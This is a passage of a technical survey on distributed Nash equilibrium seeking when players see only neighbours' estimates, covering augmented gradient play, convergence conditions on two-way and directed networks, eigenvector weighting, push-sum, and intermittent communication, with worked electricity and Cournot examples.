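dy_ij/dt = −Σ_k a_ik (y_ij − y_kj)      for j ≠ i
```

The last term of the first line, which Ye and Hu's design lacks, pulls a player's real action towards its neighbours' estimates of that action. From the same starting point, building 1 cuts its use at a rate of 39.6 because of its slope, and at a further rate of 21 because buildings 2 and 5 estimate its use at 5 and 16. Although this term lets wrong estimates affect real actions, it allows Gadjov and Pavel to prove convergence without slowing the actions down.

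The rule can come to rest only at the equilibrium. Consider the sum of the rates of change of all N estimates of player j's action, including x_j itself. On a two-way network the averaging terms in this sum cancel in pairs, leaving only the term from player j's slope. At rest the sum is zero, so every player's slope is zero at its own list. The averaging terms must then be zero too, which on a connected network means that all the lists are equal. The common list x̂ satisfies F(x̂) = 0, so it is the equilibrium.

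The same cancellation makes the rule slow. Player j's slope acts on only one of the N copies of x_j, and averaging spreads the effect over all of them, so the average copy moves at 1/N of the speed of gradient play. On the two-way rings, the slowest errors decay like e^(−0.21t) in the electricity game and e^(−0.065t) in the Cournot game, compared with e^(−2.1t) and e^(−t) under full observation. The slowest error in the Cournot game therefore takes about 10.7 units of time to halve, instead of 0.69.

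### Why monotonicity is lost

Under full observation, gradient play converges because F is strongly monotone. Under partial-decision information, the players instead follow the extended pseudo-gradient, which collects the slope each player computes from its own estimates of the actions. It equals F when all players' estimates agree, but otherwise it may not be monotone.

If firm 1 in the Cournot game raises its output by one unit and lowers its estimate of each of its five rivals by one unit, its slope changes by 2 − 5 = −3. The slope falls as the action rises, which violates monotonicity. In the electricity game the estimates have to move further. If building 1 raises its use by one unit and lowers its four estimates by six units each, its slope changes by 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2. *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks* (2020) calls this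 loss of monotonicity the main technical difficulty of the setting and notes that it occurs even when F is strongly monotone.

Gadjov and Pavel first prove convergence over any connected network by assuming that the extended pseudo-gradient is monotone. This assumption is too strong to be useful, because it holds only in games where no player's action affects another's slope. If a player's slope depends at all on another's action, the player's estimate of that action can always be wrong enough to reverse the sign, as firm 1's was.

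The loss can also cause divergence. For example, two players with costs J_1 = ½x_1² + 10x_1x_2 and J_2 = ½x_2² − 10x_1x_2 have the pseudo-gradient (x_1 + 10x_2, x_2 − 10x_1), which is strongly monotone with m = 1. Under full observation, their distance to the equilibrium (0, 0) shrinks like e^(−t). If they instead use augmented gradient play over a single two-way link of weight 1, each responds to a slightly outdated estimate of the other's action while the actions circle the equilibrium, and the errors grow like e^(0.88t). The rule converges again once the link's weight exceeds about 24.

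### Putting both errors into one inequality

The repair is to measure the disagreement among the lists as well as the distance to the equilibrium, and to show that the averaging makes up for what the slopes lose. Let ȳ be the average of the N lists, a its distance from x*, and d the total disagreement, so that d² is the sum of |y_i − ȳ|² over all players. The Lyapunov function is half the total squared error:

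V = ½ Σ_i |y_i − x*|² = ½(N·a² + d²).

Averaging lowers V at a rate of at least λ₂d². The slopes change V at the rate −Σ_i (x_i − x_i*)·s_i, where s_i is the slope that player i computes. Each action error splits into a part common to all the lists and a part due to disagreement, and so does each slope. Multiplying out gives four products:

1. The common error times the common slope. Strong monotonicity applies here, because F governs the slopes when all lists agree, and the product lowers V at a rate of at least m·a².
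2. The common error times the slope error due to disagreement, which can raise V at a rate of at most l·a·d.
3. The disagreement times the common slope, which can also raise V at a rate of at most l·a·d.
4. The disagreement times the slope error due to disagreement, which can raise V at a rate of at most l·d².

Here l is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of F and of the extended pseudo-gradient. Together the bounds give

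dV/dt ≤ −m·a² + 2l·a·d − (λ₂ − l)·d².

The right-hand side is minus a quadratic form in the two errors, with the matrix

```
 m      −l
−l    λ₂ − l
```

V falls whenever this matrix is positive definite, which requires m(λ₂ − l) > l², or

λ₂ > l²/m + l.

The entries m and λ₂ − l describe how strongly each error shrinks on its own, and l describes how much each error adds to the other. Gadjov and Pavel, who derived this condition, guarantee exponential convergence only above the higher threshold N·l²/m + l, but Tang and colleagues prove it for the lower threshold.

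Salehisadaghiani, Shi and Pavel (2017), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information*, keep the two Lipschitz constants separate. The requirement then becomes λ₂ > (l + l_e)²/(4m) + l_e, where l_e is the constant of the extended pseudo-gradient. In a quadratic game, l_e is the length of the longest row of the Jacobian, which is about 2.21 in the electricity game and 3 in the Cournot game.

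| | Electricity game | Cournot game |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ required, one constant | 5.82 | 56 |
| λ₂ required, separate constants | 4.96 | 28 |
| λ₂ of a two-way ring | 1.38 | 1 |
| λ₂ with every pair linked | 5 | 6 |

With unit weights, the five buildings just meet the sharper condition if every pair has a link, but then they don't need to estimate each other's actions. No network of six firms comes close to meeting it. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and both games converge when the players communicate over their ring networks.

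In the two-player game with rotating costs, the condition requires λ₂ to exceed about 111, while the true threshold is about 48. If the coupling in that game is b instead of 10, the condition requires about b² for large b, and the true threshold is about b²/2. So for games of this kind the condition is too strict by a factor of about two, but the λ₂ actually needed does grow with l²/m.

### Slower actions or stronger averaging

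A network with a small λ₂ can still meet the condition if the players give the averaging more weight. Tang and colleagues multiply all the averaging terms by a gain α, which replaces λ₂ by αλ₂ in the matrix. This guarantees exponential convergence for any α above (l²/m + l)/λ₂, which is about 4.2 for the buildings on their ring and 56 for the firms on theirs. Dividing every slope by α instead would produce the same trajectories, α times slower, so whether augmented gradient play meets the condition depends on the ratio of the averaging speed to the speed of the actions. However strong the averaging, the average copy of each action moves at 1/N of the speed of gradient play, so the convergence rate cannot exceed about m/N, which is 0.42 for the buildings and 0.17 for the firms.

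Gadjov and Pavel also propose speeding up only the estimates of other players' actions, by a factor 1/ε, and leaving the actions as they are. This avoids the factor N. Each action now changes slowly compared with the other copies of it, so the copies gather round the true action and the players follow gradient play at full speed. The proof treats the estimates as a fast system and the actions as a slow one, much as Ye and Hu do, and gives an explicit bound:

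ε < λ₂·m / (N√N·(l + m)·(l + λ_N)).

The estimates must therefore run about 110 times faster than the actions for the buildings on the ring, and about 1,300 times faster for the firms. The bound also shrinks quickly as players join, because of the N√N term and because λ₂ usually falls as a sparse network grows.

Choosing α or ε from these formulas requires knowing m, l and λ₂, which are properties of the whole game and network. Some designs avoid this. *Distributed averaging integral Nash equilibrium seeking on networks* (2018), for example, tunes the link weights while the algorithm runs. A separate section covers choosing gains without global knowledge.

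### Cournot games on random graphs and rings

Gadjov and Pavel tested augmented gradient play on three Cournot games, each on a random two-way network and on a two-way ring. In the first, twenty firms have unit costs of 20, 30, …, 210, and the price is 2,200 minus their total output. At the equilibrium the price is about 214, and outputs range from 194 for the lowest-cost firm to 4 for the highest-cost firm. In the second, eight firms face a price of 600 minus the sum of the squares of their outputs. In the third, twenty firms have steeper costs and may produce at most 200 units each. At the equilibrium, two firms produce 200 units and thirteen produce nothing. Where outputs have limits, the projection step applies to the actions but not to the estimates.

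| Game | Range of outputs | Random network | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty firms | No limits | Converged (λ₂ = 4.95) | Converged |
| Twenty firms | 0 to 200 | Converged (λ₂ = 3.13) | Converged |
| Twenty firms, steeper costs | 0 to 200 | Converged (λ₂ = 1.87) | Converged |
| Eight firms, squared outputs | No limits | Converged (λ₂ = 1.67) | Failed; converged with estimates 200 times faster |
| Eight firms, squared outputs | 0 to 20 | Converged (λ₂ = 0.83) | Converged with averaging 200 times stronger |

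None of these networks meets the condition λ₂ > l²/m + l. With twenty firms, m = 1 and l = 21, so λ₂ would have to exceed 462, but even linking every pair of firms gives only 20. Near the equilibrium of the eight-firm game, λ₂ would have to be several hundred. Gadjov and Pavel attribute the success of the first game on the ring to their theorem for monotone extended pseudo-gradients, but the theorem does not apply because a firm in that game can reverse its slope as firm 1 does above.

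The real reason is the symmetry of the Jacobian. Suppose that some pattern of errors failed to die out, and varied like e^(st) with the real part of s at least zero. Let u be the list of slopes in that pattern. Each slope enters the network at one player, and averaging spreads it through the matrix G = (sI + L)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Following the slopes once round the loop gives

u + (A∘G)u = 0,

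where A is the Jacobian and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. On a connected two-way network the real part of G has no negative eigenvalues. If A is symmetric and positive definite, a theorem of Schur says that the entry-by-entry product has none either. The equation then forces u to be zero, and what remains is pure averaging, which dies out. Augmented gradient play therefore converges on every connected two-way network in every quadratic game with a symmetric, positive definite Jacobian. This covers the electricity game and both kinds of linear Cournot game, without any condition on λ₂. The two-player game that diverged has a Jacobian with 10 and −10 off the diagonal, as far from symmetric as it can be.

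The same argument, slightly extended, shows that small errors also die out in the eight-firm game on any connected network. The failure on the ring therefore probably comes from the starting point. Gadjov and Pavel drew the starting values at random between 0 and 20. If the draws were uniform, a typical firm would start out believing that its seven rivals' squared outputs sum to about 930, which implies a price far below zero. It would cut its output sharply, and with no lower limit the output could become negative. The cost formula has no minimum for negative outputs, so the firm could keep cutting indefinitely. Updating the estimates faster corrects the false belief before the output has gone too far.

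### Estimates in rounds, and with less help from the game

Real players exchange messages in rounds, and a large gain on the averaging then forces small steps. Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Fast generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information*, point out that gradient methods in this setting have guarantees only for small or vanishing steps, and that the main alternative is to let the players communicate many times between updates until their lists agree. Their own method replaces the gradient step by a small optimisation problem. In every round, each player:

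1. averages its estimates of the others with its neighbours' estimates;
2. picks the action that minimises its own cost at those estimates, plus a penalty for moving far from its last action and a penalty for departing from what its neighbours believe that action to be.

The second penalty serves the same purpose as the correction term in augmented gradient play. Players exchange messages once per round, and the permitted step sizes do not shrink to zero as the number of players grows. In simulations, the method needed far fewer rounds than gradient methods and less computation in total, although each round requires more. The analysis still requires F to be strongly monotone and Lipschitz.

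Salehisadaghiani and colleagues keep the gradient step, but each player also stores the running sum of its past disagreements with its neighbours and subtracts it in the next update. The correction therefore grows while a disagreement persists. They add a multiple of the Laplacian to the extended pseudo-gradient and prove that the sum is strongly monotone when one of the two points compared is a state of full agreement. This restricted property is enough for the proof because the equilibrium is such a state, and the players can use a constant step size. Earlier methods based on random pairwise exchanges needed step sizes that shrink to zero.

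Strong monotonicity of F is still the usual assumption. Li and Pavel use it, together with a Lipschitz extended pseudo-gradient, when players have partial information. *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes* (2021) allows F to violate monotonicity by a limited amount, so that (x − z)·(F(x) − F(z)) ≥ −μ|x − z|² for some μ > 0, provided that F is Lipschitz and two different lists of actions never give nearly the same F. The players use a modified rule with extra variables, and the proof again splits the lists into their average and their disagreement.

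In all these designs a player can set its action directly, but a robot with momentum cannot, and its neighbours have to estimate its position and speed while it is being controlled. Cao and Yin (2026), in *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent an estimator for the states of all agents, built from its own measurements and its neighbours' estimates. If the agents have linear dynamics and bounded inputs, and the two-way network is connected, the estimates converge to the true states, and no agent needs to know the inputs of distant agents. Each agent raises its own averaging gain for as long as it disagrees with its neighbours. Measurement noise keeps the disagreement from disappearing, so the gains would grow without limit. Cao and Yin therefore add a term that lets the gains decay, which leaves a small permanent error. They name Nash equilibrium seeking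 as one application.

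## Do one-way links change the answer or only the proof?

The previous section used the symmetry of two-way networks to show that augmented gradient play can rest only at the equilibrium and that averaging shrinks the total squared error. Neither argument works as it stands when player i hears player j but j does not hear i. The equilibrium stays the same for players who keep a full list of estimates, and only the proof has to change, but one-way links can change the answer for players who track only a shared total.

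### News of every action must reach every player

If the one-way ring loses its link from building 5 to building 1, building 1 receives no information from the others. Under augmented gradient play, its estimates of the other four buildings' use then never change. If it starts at 21 units and its estimates are also 21 each, it settles where 2.2·x_1 + 8.4 + 5 − 20 = 0, at 3 units instead of 3.94. Ye and Hu's rule does worse because building 1's estimate of its own action is also frozen. The slope stays at 39.6, so building 1 cuts its use at the same speed forever.

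A cleverer rule would not help. Suppose that no path leads from player j to player i, and let U contain player i and everyone with a path to i. No link enters U from outside, so player j's cost function cannot influence anyone in U. If building 5 needs 43 units instead of 30, the equilibrium total rises by 10 units and building 1's equilibrium use falls by 0.48 units. Building 1 gets no information about the change, so it behaves the same in both games and cannot reach its equilibrium use in both.

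The requirement therefore depends on which players affect which others. In *The END*, Bianchi and Grammatico (2022) require, for each player j, that the links carrying estimates of j's action contain a path from j to everyone who keeps such an estimate. If every cost depends on every action and all estimates travel over one network, this is the same as requiring that network to be strongly connected.

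Fewer links can suffice when each player's cost depends on only a few others. *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Non-doubly Stochastic Communication Weight Matrix* (Salehisadaghiani and Pavel, 2016) uses a second directed graph to show whose action affects whose cost. The communication graph must contain a transitive reduction of this second graph, meaning a smallest set of arrows that preserves all its paths. Bianchi and Grammatico also let agents relay estimates. In their four-agent example, agent 3 keeps an estimate it has no use for because agent 4 needs it and can't get it any other way.

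### How much each player counts

Strong connectivity doesn't make players equally influential. Take three players who exchange numbers in rounds, each replacing its own number by a weighted average. Row i of the matrix W holds player i's weights:

```
      1/2  1/2   0
W =    0   1/2  1/2
      1/3  1/3  1/3
```

Player 1 hears player 2, player 2 hears player 3, and player 3 hears both of the others. The network is strongly connected, since information can travel from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. It isn't weight-balanced, because players 1, 2 and 3 give total weights of ½, ½ and ⅔ to others but receive ⅓, ⅚ and ½ from them.

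The left eigenvector ξ is the list of positive weights that add up to one and satisfy ξᵀW = ξᵀ. Here ξ = (2/9, 4/9, 1/3). For example, the middle column of W gives ½ × 2/9 + ½ × 4/9 + ⅓ × 1/3 = 4/9. Since the Laplacian is L = I − W, this condition is equivalent to ξᵀL = 0. The weighted average ξ_1z_1 + ξ_2z_2 + ξ_3z_3 therefore stays constant as the players average, so it must be the value they agree on.

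If the players start with (18, 0, 0), their numbers become (9, 0, 6), then (4.5, 3, 5), and approach 4, whereas the ordinary average of the starting numbers is 6. Player 1's number counts for less than a third because only player 3 listens to it, and player 2's counts the most because both other players listen to it. On a balanced network, every entry of ξ is 1/N.

### One owner for each action

In distributed optimisation, this imbalance changes the answer. Suppose three agents must agree on one number θ, and their private costs are (θ − 18)², θ² and θ². The sum is lowest at θ = 6, but if the agents average with W and take ever smaller gradient steps on their own costs, they approach 4. *On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2015) shows more generally that the agents agree on the minimiser of the sum of ξ_i·f_i, where f_i is agent i's cost. *Distributed Random-Fixed Projected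 Algorithm for Constrained Optimization Over Digraphs* (2017) concludes that the standard method does not apply to unbalanced graphs.

It would be natural to expect the same of a game, but a game has a different structure. Let Y be the table whose row i is player i's list of estimates. Under augmented gradient play with gain α on the averaging, the players are at rest when

αLY + D = 0,

where D is a diagonal matrix with s_i, the slope that player i computes, in position i. D is diagonal because player i's slope moves only player i's own action. Multiply from the left by ξᵀ. The averaging term vanishes, and column j leaves

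ξ_j·s_j = 0.

Since ξ_j is positive, every slope is zero. Then LY = 0, so all the lists are equal because the network is strongly connected. Their common value x̂ satisfies F(x̂) = 0, so the players can rest only at the Nash equilibrium, whatever the weights.

In the optimisation problem all the slopes act on the same variable, so they share one column, and the same multiplication gives the single equation ξ_1s_1 + ξ_2s_2 + ξ_3s_3 = 0. The weights matter there because the slopes can cancel one another. In a game each action has one owner, so each slope has its own column and cannot cancel with another. Limits on the actions don't change this. With a projection step, the same multiplication shows that no player's step moves its action, which is the equilibrium condition with limits.

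Imbalance does change how fast each player moves. The weighted average of everyone's copies of action j moves at the rate −ξ_j·s_j, so once the lists nearly agree, player j follows gradient play at a fraction ξ_j of full speed. If buildings 1, 2 and 3 played the electricity game by themselves over the network above, they would move at 2/9, 4/9 and 1/3 of full speed towards the same equilibrium as on any other network, (5.65, 10.42, 15.18). Unequal speeds don't prevent convergence when F is strongly monotone. If V is the sum of (x_j − x_j*)²/ξ_j, the speeds cancel out of its derivative, which is −2(x − x*)·F(x) ≤ −2m|x − x*|², as before.

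### Repairing the proof

The players must also reach the right resting point, and here the earlier proof fails. On an unbalanced network, averaging can increase the total squared error. Suppose the three players overestimate an action by 3, 4 and 3. After one round of averaging with W, the errors are 3.5, 3.5 and 3.33. The sum of their squares rises from 34 to 35.6 because player 2 had the worst estimate and the most listeners. If we weight the squares by ξ, the sum falls from 12.1 to 11.9.

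Weighting each player's errors by ξ_i is not quite enough, because the slopes would then enter with unequal weights and strong monotonicity would no longer apply to them directly. The remedy is to give player i's estimate of player j's action the weight ξ_i/ξ_j:

V = ½ Σ_j Σ_i (ξ_i/ξ_j)·(y_ij − x_j*)².

Player j's own action has weight ξ_j/ξ_j = 1, so the slopes contribute −Σ_j (x_j − x_j*)·s_j to dV/dt, as on a two-way network. The averaging lowers V whenever the lists disagree, because multiplying row i of L by ξ_i produces the Laplacian of a balanced network. The two-by-two inequality from the previous section still holds with different constants. So augmented gradient play converges exponentially on every strongly connected digraph once the averaging gain is large enough, and no player has to know ξ.

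Researchers took some time to reach this conclusion. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel's 2016 rule already used no eigenvector. In each round, one random player averages its estimates with those of one random in-neighbour and takes a gradient step, and the steps shrink over time. They proved that the rule converges to the equilibrium with probability one, even though the average of the estimates drifts. In 2020, Tang and colleagues rescaled the averaging by ξ, described this as the way to make the resting point a Nash equilibrium, and warned in their simulated example that the uncorrected rule "might fail". Bianchi and Grammatico settled the question for rules that run in rounds by proving linear convergence for any weights whose rows sum to one, provided the step is small enough. Their proof uses the weights ξ_i/ξ_j.

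The uncorrected rule works at any gain in Tang and colleagues' example, an eight-firm Cournot game whose Jacobian is symmetric and positive definite. The previous section's proof for such games extends to one-way networks. Dividing column j of G, the matrix that describes how averaging spreads each slope, by ξ_j gives a matrix whose average with its conjugate transpose has no negative eigenvalues, so Schur's theorem applies again. The rule therefore converges in both worked games on every strongly connected digraph. On one-way rings with unit weights, the slowest errors decay like e^(−0.22t) in the electricity game and e^(−0.07t) in the Cournot game. These rates are slightly faster than on the two-way rings (0.21 and 0.065), which have twice as many arrows.

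### Gains that work for any strongly monotone game

Games without a symmetric Jacobian need enough averaging, and Tang and colleagues give the threshold α > (l²/m + l)/λ₂. This threshold also holds on balanced digraphs if λ₂ comes from the symmetric part of the Laplacian, (L + Lᵀ)/2. *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks with linear convergence* (2020) identifies this symmetric part as the Laplacian of a connected two-way network. The antisymmetric part changes the estimates but contributes nothing to dV/dt.

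A one-way ring is balanced, since every player receives from one neighbour and sends to one. With five players λ₂ is 0.69, so the electricity game needs a gain above about 8.4. With six players λ₂ is 0.5, and the Cournot game needs a gain above 112. Both gain thresholds are twice those for the two-way rings, because the symmetric part of a one-way ring's Laplacian is half the two-way ring's Laplacian.

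For unbalanced digraphs, Tang and colleagues multiply all of player i's averaging weights by ξ_i. In the three-player example, player 1 then gives weight 1/9 to player 2, player 2 gives 2/9 to player 3, and player 3 gives 1/9 to each of the others. Each player's incoming and outgoing weights now match, at 1/9 for player 1 and 2/9 for players 2 and 3. The same formula applies with the λ₂ of the rescaled network, which is 1/6, so the three buildings would need a gain above about 31. The players don't have to know ξ in advance, because each can learn its own entry through a further round of averaging while the game runs.

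The eight firms in the simulation have unit costs 4, 8, …, 32 and face a price of 270 minus their total output. Their equilibrium outputs run from 42 down to 14. The eigenvector is (4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1)/18, so the two most influential firms each count four times as much as each of the three least influential. Tang and colleagues tried gains of 2 and 10, and the firms reached the equilibrium with both, faster with 10. The formula requires a gain of at least 90 on any network of eight players with unit weights, so it is as conservative here as on two-way networks.

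### Dividing by the eigenvector

Bianchi and Grammatico had earlier given a version in rounds, in *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks*. In every round, each player:

1. averages the lists that it receives with its own, using weights that add up to one;
2. moves its own action down the slope, evaluated at the averaged list, with a step of α/ξ_i;
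3. projects the action back into its allowed range if necessary.

The division cancels the unequal speeds. In the three-player example, the players multiply their steps by 4.5, 2.25 and 3, so the weighted average of each action moves as it would in plain gradient play with step α.

Bianchi and Grammatico's central observation is that whether averaging brings estimates closer depends on how distance is measured. With W, averaging can increase the ordinary distance between two sets of estimates by up to 2.8 per cent a round, but when distance is weighted by ξ, averaging shrinks the disagreement to at most 54 per cent of its previous size. They prove that such a factor below one exists for every strongly connected digraph on which each player also gives weight to its own list, and they give a formula for it. Dividing the slopes by ξ_i makes the pseudo-gradient strongly monotone in the matching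 weighted distance, so one measure of error covers both the averaging and the gradient steps. For every small enough α, the total error falls by at least a constant factor per round.

A "small enough" step is very small in practice. In a simulated market with 20 firms and seven locations, the condition allowed a step of about 0.00003, but the firms still converged, and much faster, with a step 400 times larger. Bianchi and Grammatico's 2022 result removes the division, so the players move at unequal speeds but need to know one less thing.

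### Leader-following estimates need no balance

Ye and Hu's design never relied on cancellation between players, so it adapts to one-way links more easily. Write e for the list of all N² estimation errors y_ij − x_j. While the actions stand still, the errors obey

de/dt = −(L⊗I + B)e.

L⊗I stands for N copies of the Laplacian, one for each action the players estimate. B is a diagonal matrix with entries a_ij, which are positive where player i hears player j directly. Ye and Hu state that the errors converge to zero on connected two-way networks. The errors also converge to zero on every strongly connected directed graph.

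To see why, consider the estimates of one player's action, say player j's. They involve the matrix L + B_j, where B_j is diagonal with entries a_1j, …, a_Nj. Suppose (L + B_j)v = 0 for some list v, and let i be a node where |v_i| is largest. Row i says that

(d_i + a_ij)·v_i = Σ_k a_ik·v_k,

where d_i is the in-degree of node i. The right-hand side can't exceed d_i·|v_i| in size. So if player i hears j directly, v_i must be zero. If it doesn't, every node that i hears must have the same value as i. Repeat the argument at those nodes, then at the nodes they hear, and so on. Strong connectivity guarantees that this eventually reaches a player who hears j directly, where the value is zero. The largest entry of v is therefore zero, and L + B_j is non-singular. A standard bound on eigenvalues (Gershgorin's theorem) then places all of them in the half of the plane where real parts are positive.

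It follows that for every positive definite matrix Q there is a positive definite matrix P with

P(L⊗I + B) + (L⊗I + B)ᵀP = Q.

The quantity eᵀPe then falls at the rate eᵀQe, so it is the natural Lyapunov function for the estimates. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Games of High-Order Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems* (Deng and Luo, 2021) uses Q equal to the identity matrix. One choice of P that always works multiplies player i's errors by ξ_i. The eigenvector therefore appears again in the analysis, but no player uses it. On a balanced network, P can be the identity.

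Convergence may still be slow. On the one-way ring of five, the estimation errors decay like e^(−0.14t), compared with e^(−0.32t) on the two-way ring. The actions must also change much more slowly. With Ye and Hu's rule, the electricity game converges on the one-way ring only if the factor ε is below about 0.23, compared with about 2.8 on the two-way ring. The cause is again y_ii. On a one-way ring, information about building 1's use has to pass through all four other buildings before building 1 can respond to its own action.

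Deng and Luo avoid that delay by evaluating each slope at the player's actual action and its estimates of the others. For the electricity game, this removes the limit on ε on every strongly connected digraph. It does so because each estimate is a weighted average of the action's past values, so it never varies more widely than the action, and because a building's own effect on its slope is larger than the combined effect of the other four. The argument covers any quadratic game that passes the diagonal dominance test, which the Cournot game fails. Deng and Luo themselves treat a harder problem, in which the players are machines with high-order nonlinear dynamics, such as generators or vehicles, and prove exponential convergence on unbalanced digraphs for strongly monotone games.

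### What each player must know about the network

The rows of the matrix W sum to one. Such weights are easy to set up because each node needs to know only how many messages it receives. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (2020) gives the usual method, in which each node gives equal weight to every message it receives, counting its own value as one of them. Applying this method to the three-player network gives W.

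The alternative is to let the sender choose. Each node divides its value equally among itself and its listeners, and each listener adds up what it receives. The columns of the matrix then sum to one:

```
      1/2  1/3   0
C =    0   1/3  1/2
      1/2  1/3  1/2
```

This preserves the sum of the values but not agreement among them. Three players who all hold 6 would hold (5, 5, 8) after one round. The usual fix, push-sum, gives each player a second number that starts at 1 and goes through the same exchange. After one round these numbers are (5/6, 5/6, 4/3), and dividing (5, 5, 8) by them gives 6 for everyone. The ratios converge to the ordinary average on any strongly connected digraph.

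| | Row weights (W) | Column weights (C) | Column weights with push-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player must know | How many players it hears | How many players hear it | How many players hear it |
| What averaging preserves | Agreement | The sum | The sum, and agreement of the ratios |
| One shared decision | Minimiser of a weighted sum | Right on average, but copies disagree | Correct minimiser |
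| Full lists in a game | Correct equilibrium | Lists disagree, so wrong slopes | Correct equilibrium |
| Tracking a total in a game | Wrong total | Estimates disagree | Correct total |

With full lists, then, players need to agree but don't need equal influence, so row weights suit the game. With column weights alone, the three players' lists would settle in the proportions 2 : 3 : 4, and their slopes would be zero at lists that don't match the actual actions. Optimisation methods that keep row weights have to correct for unequal influence. *Linear convergence in optimization over directed graphs with row-stochastic matrices* (2016) does so by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of ξ_i. This requires every agent to know its own identifying number, which players who keep lists of each other's actions already have.

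Row weights also suit unreliable equipment, because a player using them can average whatever has arrived. Bianchi and Grammatico point out that a broadcasting node may not know who can receive its signal, and that column weights become impractical if links can fail.

### When the players track only a total

Imbalance is harmless except in the case shown in the last row of the table. When the buildings on the one-way ring estimated only their average use, the mean of their estimates stayed equal to the true mean because the ring is balanced. With row weights on an unbalanced network, each round instead preserves the weighted average, so the estimates settle at Σ_i ξ_i·x_i.

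For buildings 1, 2 and 3 on the network W, this gives an estimated total of 32.6 instead of 31.0, so each building uses 0.07 units less than at the equilibrium. This error is small because the price barely reacts to any one building. But it doesn't shrink with time or with smaller steps, because the players have agreed on the wrong total.

Published methods avoid this through their assumptions about the weights. Bianchi and Grammatico do not require balanced weights when players estimate individual actions, but their theorem for aggregative games does. Chen and Ma use push-sum, so each player needs to know only how many players receive its messages. *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games* (2025) develops an algorithm that converges linearly for players who communicate over a directed graph and know only their own costs and their neighbours' messages.

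## How much silence can the players survive when all links drop together?

Under every rule so far, the players could correct their estimates at every moment. Zhai and colleagues instead study strongly connected directed graphs whose links all work or all fail at the same time. The players exchange estimates during communication times and hear nothing during silent times. During a silence, they keep adjusting their actions using old information until the links return.

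### Frozen estimates, moving actions

The rule is Ye and Hu's leader-following design with a switch added. In communication time the players update their estimates as in that design, and in silent time the estimates stay fixed, so dy_ij/dt = 0. The actions move all the time, at the rate

dx_i/dt = −k · ∂J_i/∂x_i(y_i).

The action gain k plays the same role as Ye and Hu's factor ε. Zhai and colleagues let k differ between players, but a common value is enough here.

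The players start the electricity game at (21, 5, 1, 13, 16), with every estimate at zero, including each building's estimate of its own use. Building 1 uses 21 units and should end up near 4. But its slope at these estimates is 5 − 20 = −15, so it raises its use at a rate of 15k until the estimates improve. If all links dropped at the start, it would keep raising its use at that rate throughout the silence.

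Zhai and colleagues expect the players to converge faster if they hold their estimates at the last values during a silence than if they reset them to zero. If the players are at the equilibrium and their estimates are exact, holding the estimates keeps the slopes at zero, so the players stay there through a silence of any length. If the estimates were reset to zero, building i would raise its use at the rate k(2q_i − 5) in every silence, and the buildings could never settle.

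### The communication ratio

To prove convergence, Zhai and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V with two parts. One measures how far the actions are from the equilibrium, and the other measures the estimation errors, weighted by the matrix P that the previous section obtained from L⊗I + B. They show that V falls at some rate a > 0 while the links work, and rises at a rate of at most b > 0 while they don't:

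dV/dt ≤ −aV in communication time, and dV/dt ≤ bV in silent time.

V doesn't jump when the links switch, so the bounds multiply. If the links have worked for a total of t_on and failed for a total of t_off, then

V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−a·t_on + b·t_off).

Let r be the communication ratio, the share of time in which the links work. Then t_on = r·t and t_off = (1 − r)·t, and the exponent is −(a·r − b(1 − r))·t. V therefore shrinks exponentially if

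r > b/(a + b).

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the links must work more than 60 per cent of the time. If they work 70 per cent of the time, V falls at an average rate of 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05, a quarter of the rate with permanent links.

The same threshold appears outside games. *Stabilizing switching signals* (Kundu and Chatterjee, 2017) collects results on systems that switch between stable and unstable behaviour, and one of them bounds the unstable share of time by a/(a + b). It also covers the case where no single V works for both kinds of behaviour. If the two measures of error can differ by a factor μ, each switch may multiply the bound by μ, so the links must not switch too often. With the rates above, a ratio of 70 per cent and μ = 2, the average time between switches would have to exceed ln 2/0.05 ≈ 13.9. Zhai and colleagues use one V throughout, so the links can switch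 arbitrarily often.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking of Noncooperative Games with Communication Constraints*, derive a lower bound on the average communication rate for networks where each link's weight is a matrix instead of a single number. Matrix weights make sense when an action has several components, such as a robot's two coordinates, because a link may pass on one component and not another. Their rule also combines gradient play with leader-following estimates, and their proof also uses a Lyapunov function.

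### Which schedules qualify

Real interruptions rarely follow a fixed timetable, so the theorems make different assumptions about the schedule. A cycle is a communication time together with the silence after it. In each row of the table, the ratio in the last column must exceed b/(a + b).

| Condition | Demand on the schedule | Ratio that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Every cycle is the same | Communication time divided by cycle length |
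| Quasi-periodic | Every communication time lasts at least θ, every cycle at most P | θ/P |
| Minimum ratio | The links work for at least a certain share of each cycle | That share |
| Average ratio | The links work for at least a share ϑ of every time window | ϑ |

The quasi-periodic condition combines the shortest communication time with the longest cycle, even if the two come from different cycles. The minimum ratio depends on the worst cycle. As stated, Zhai and colleagues' result for the minimum ratio requires only that the silent share stay below one, but their proof also needs the communication share to exceed the threshold. They introduce the average ratio because it lets a long communication time make up for a short one.

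Their definition of the average ratio contains a misprint and a gap. As printed, it requires the silent time in every window to be at least a share 1 − ϑ, where the proof needs "at most". With that corrected, the definition still demands that the links work for part of every window, however short, and no window inside a silence can satisfy this. Zhai and colleagues mention that an "elastic coefficient" can deal with such windows. Kundu and Chatterjee's version has one built in. It amounts to

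communication time in the window ≥ ϑ·(length of the window) − T₀,

for some constant T₀. A silence can then last up to T₀/ϑ. The price is a larger constant in the bound, which becomes

V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^((a + b)T₀)·e^(−(aϑ − b(1 − ϑ))t).

The threshold for ϑ stays the same. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025), a tutorial on optimisation methods that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, uses the same constant.

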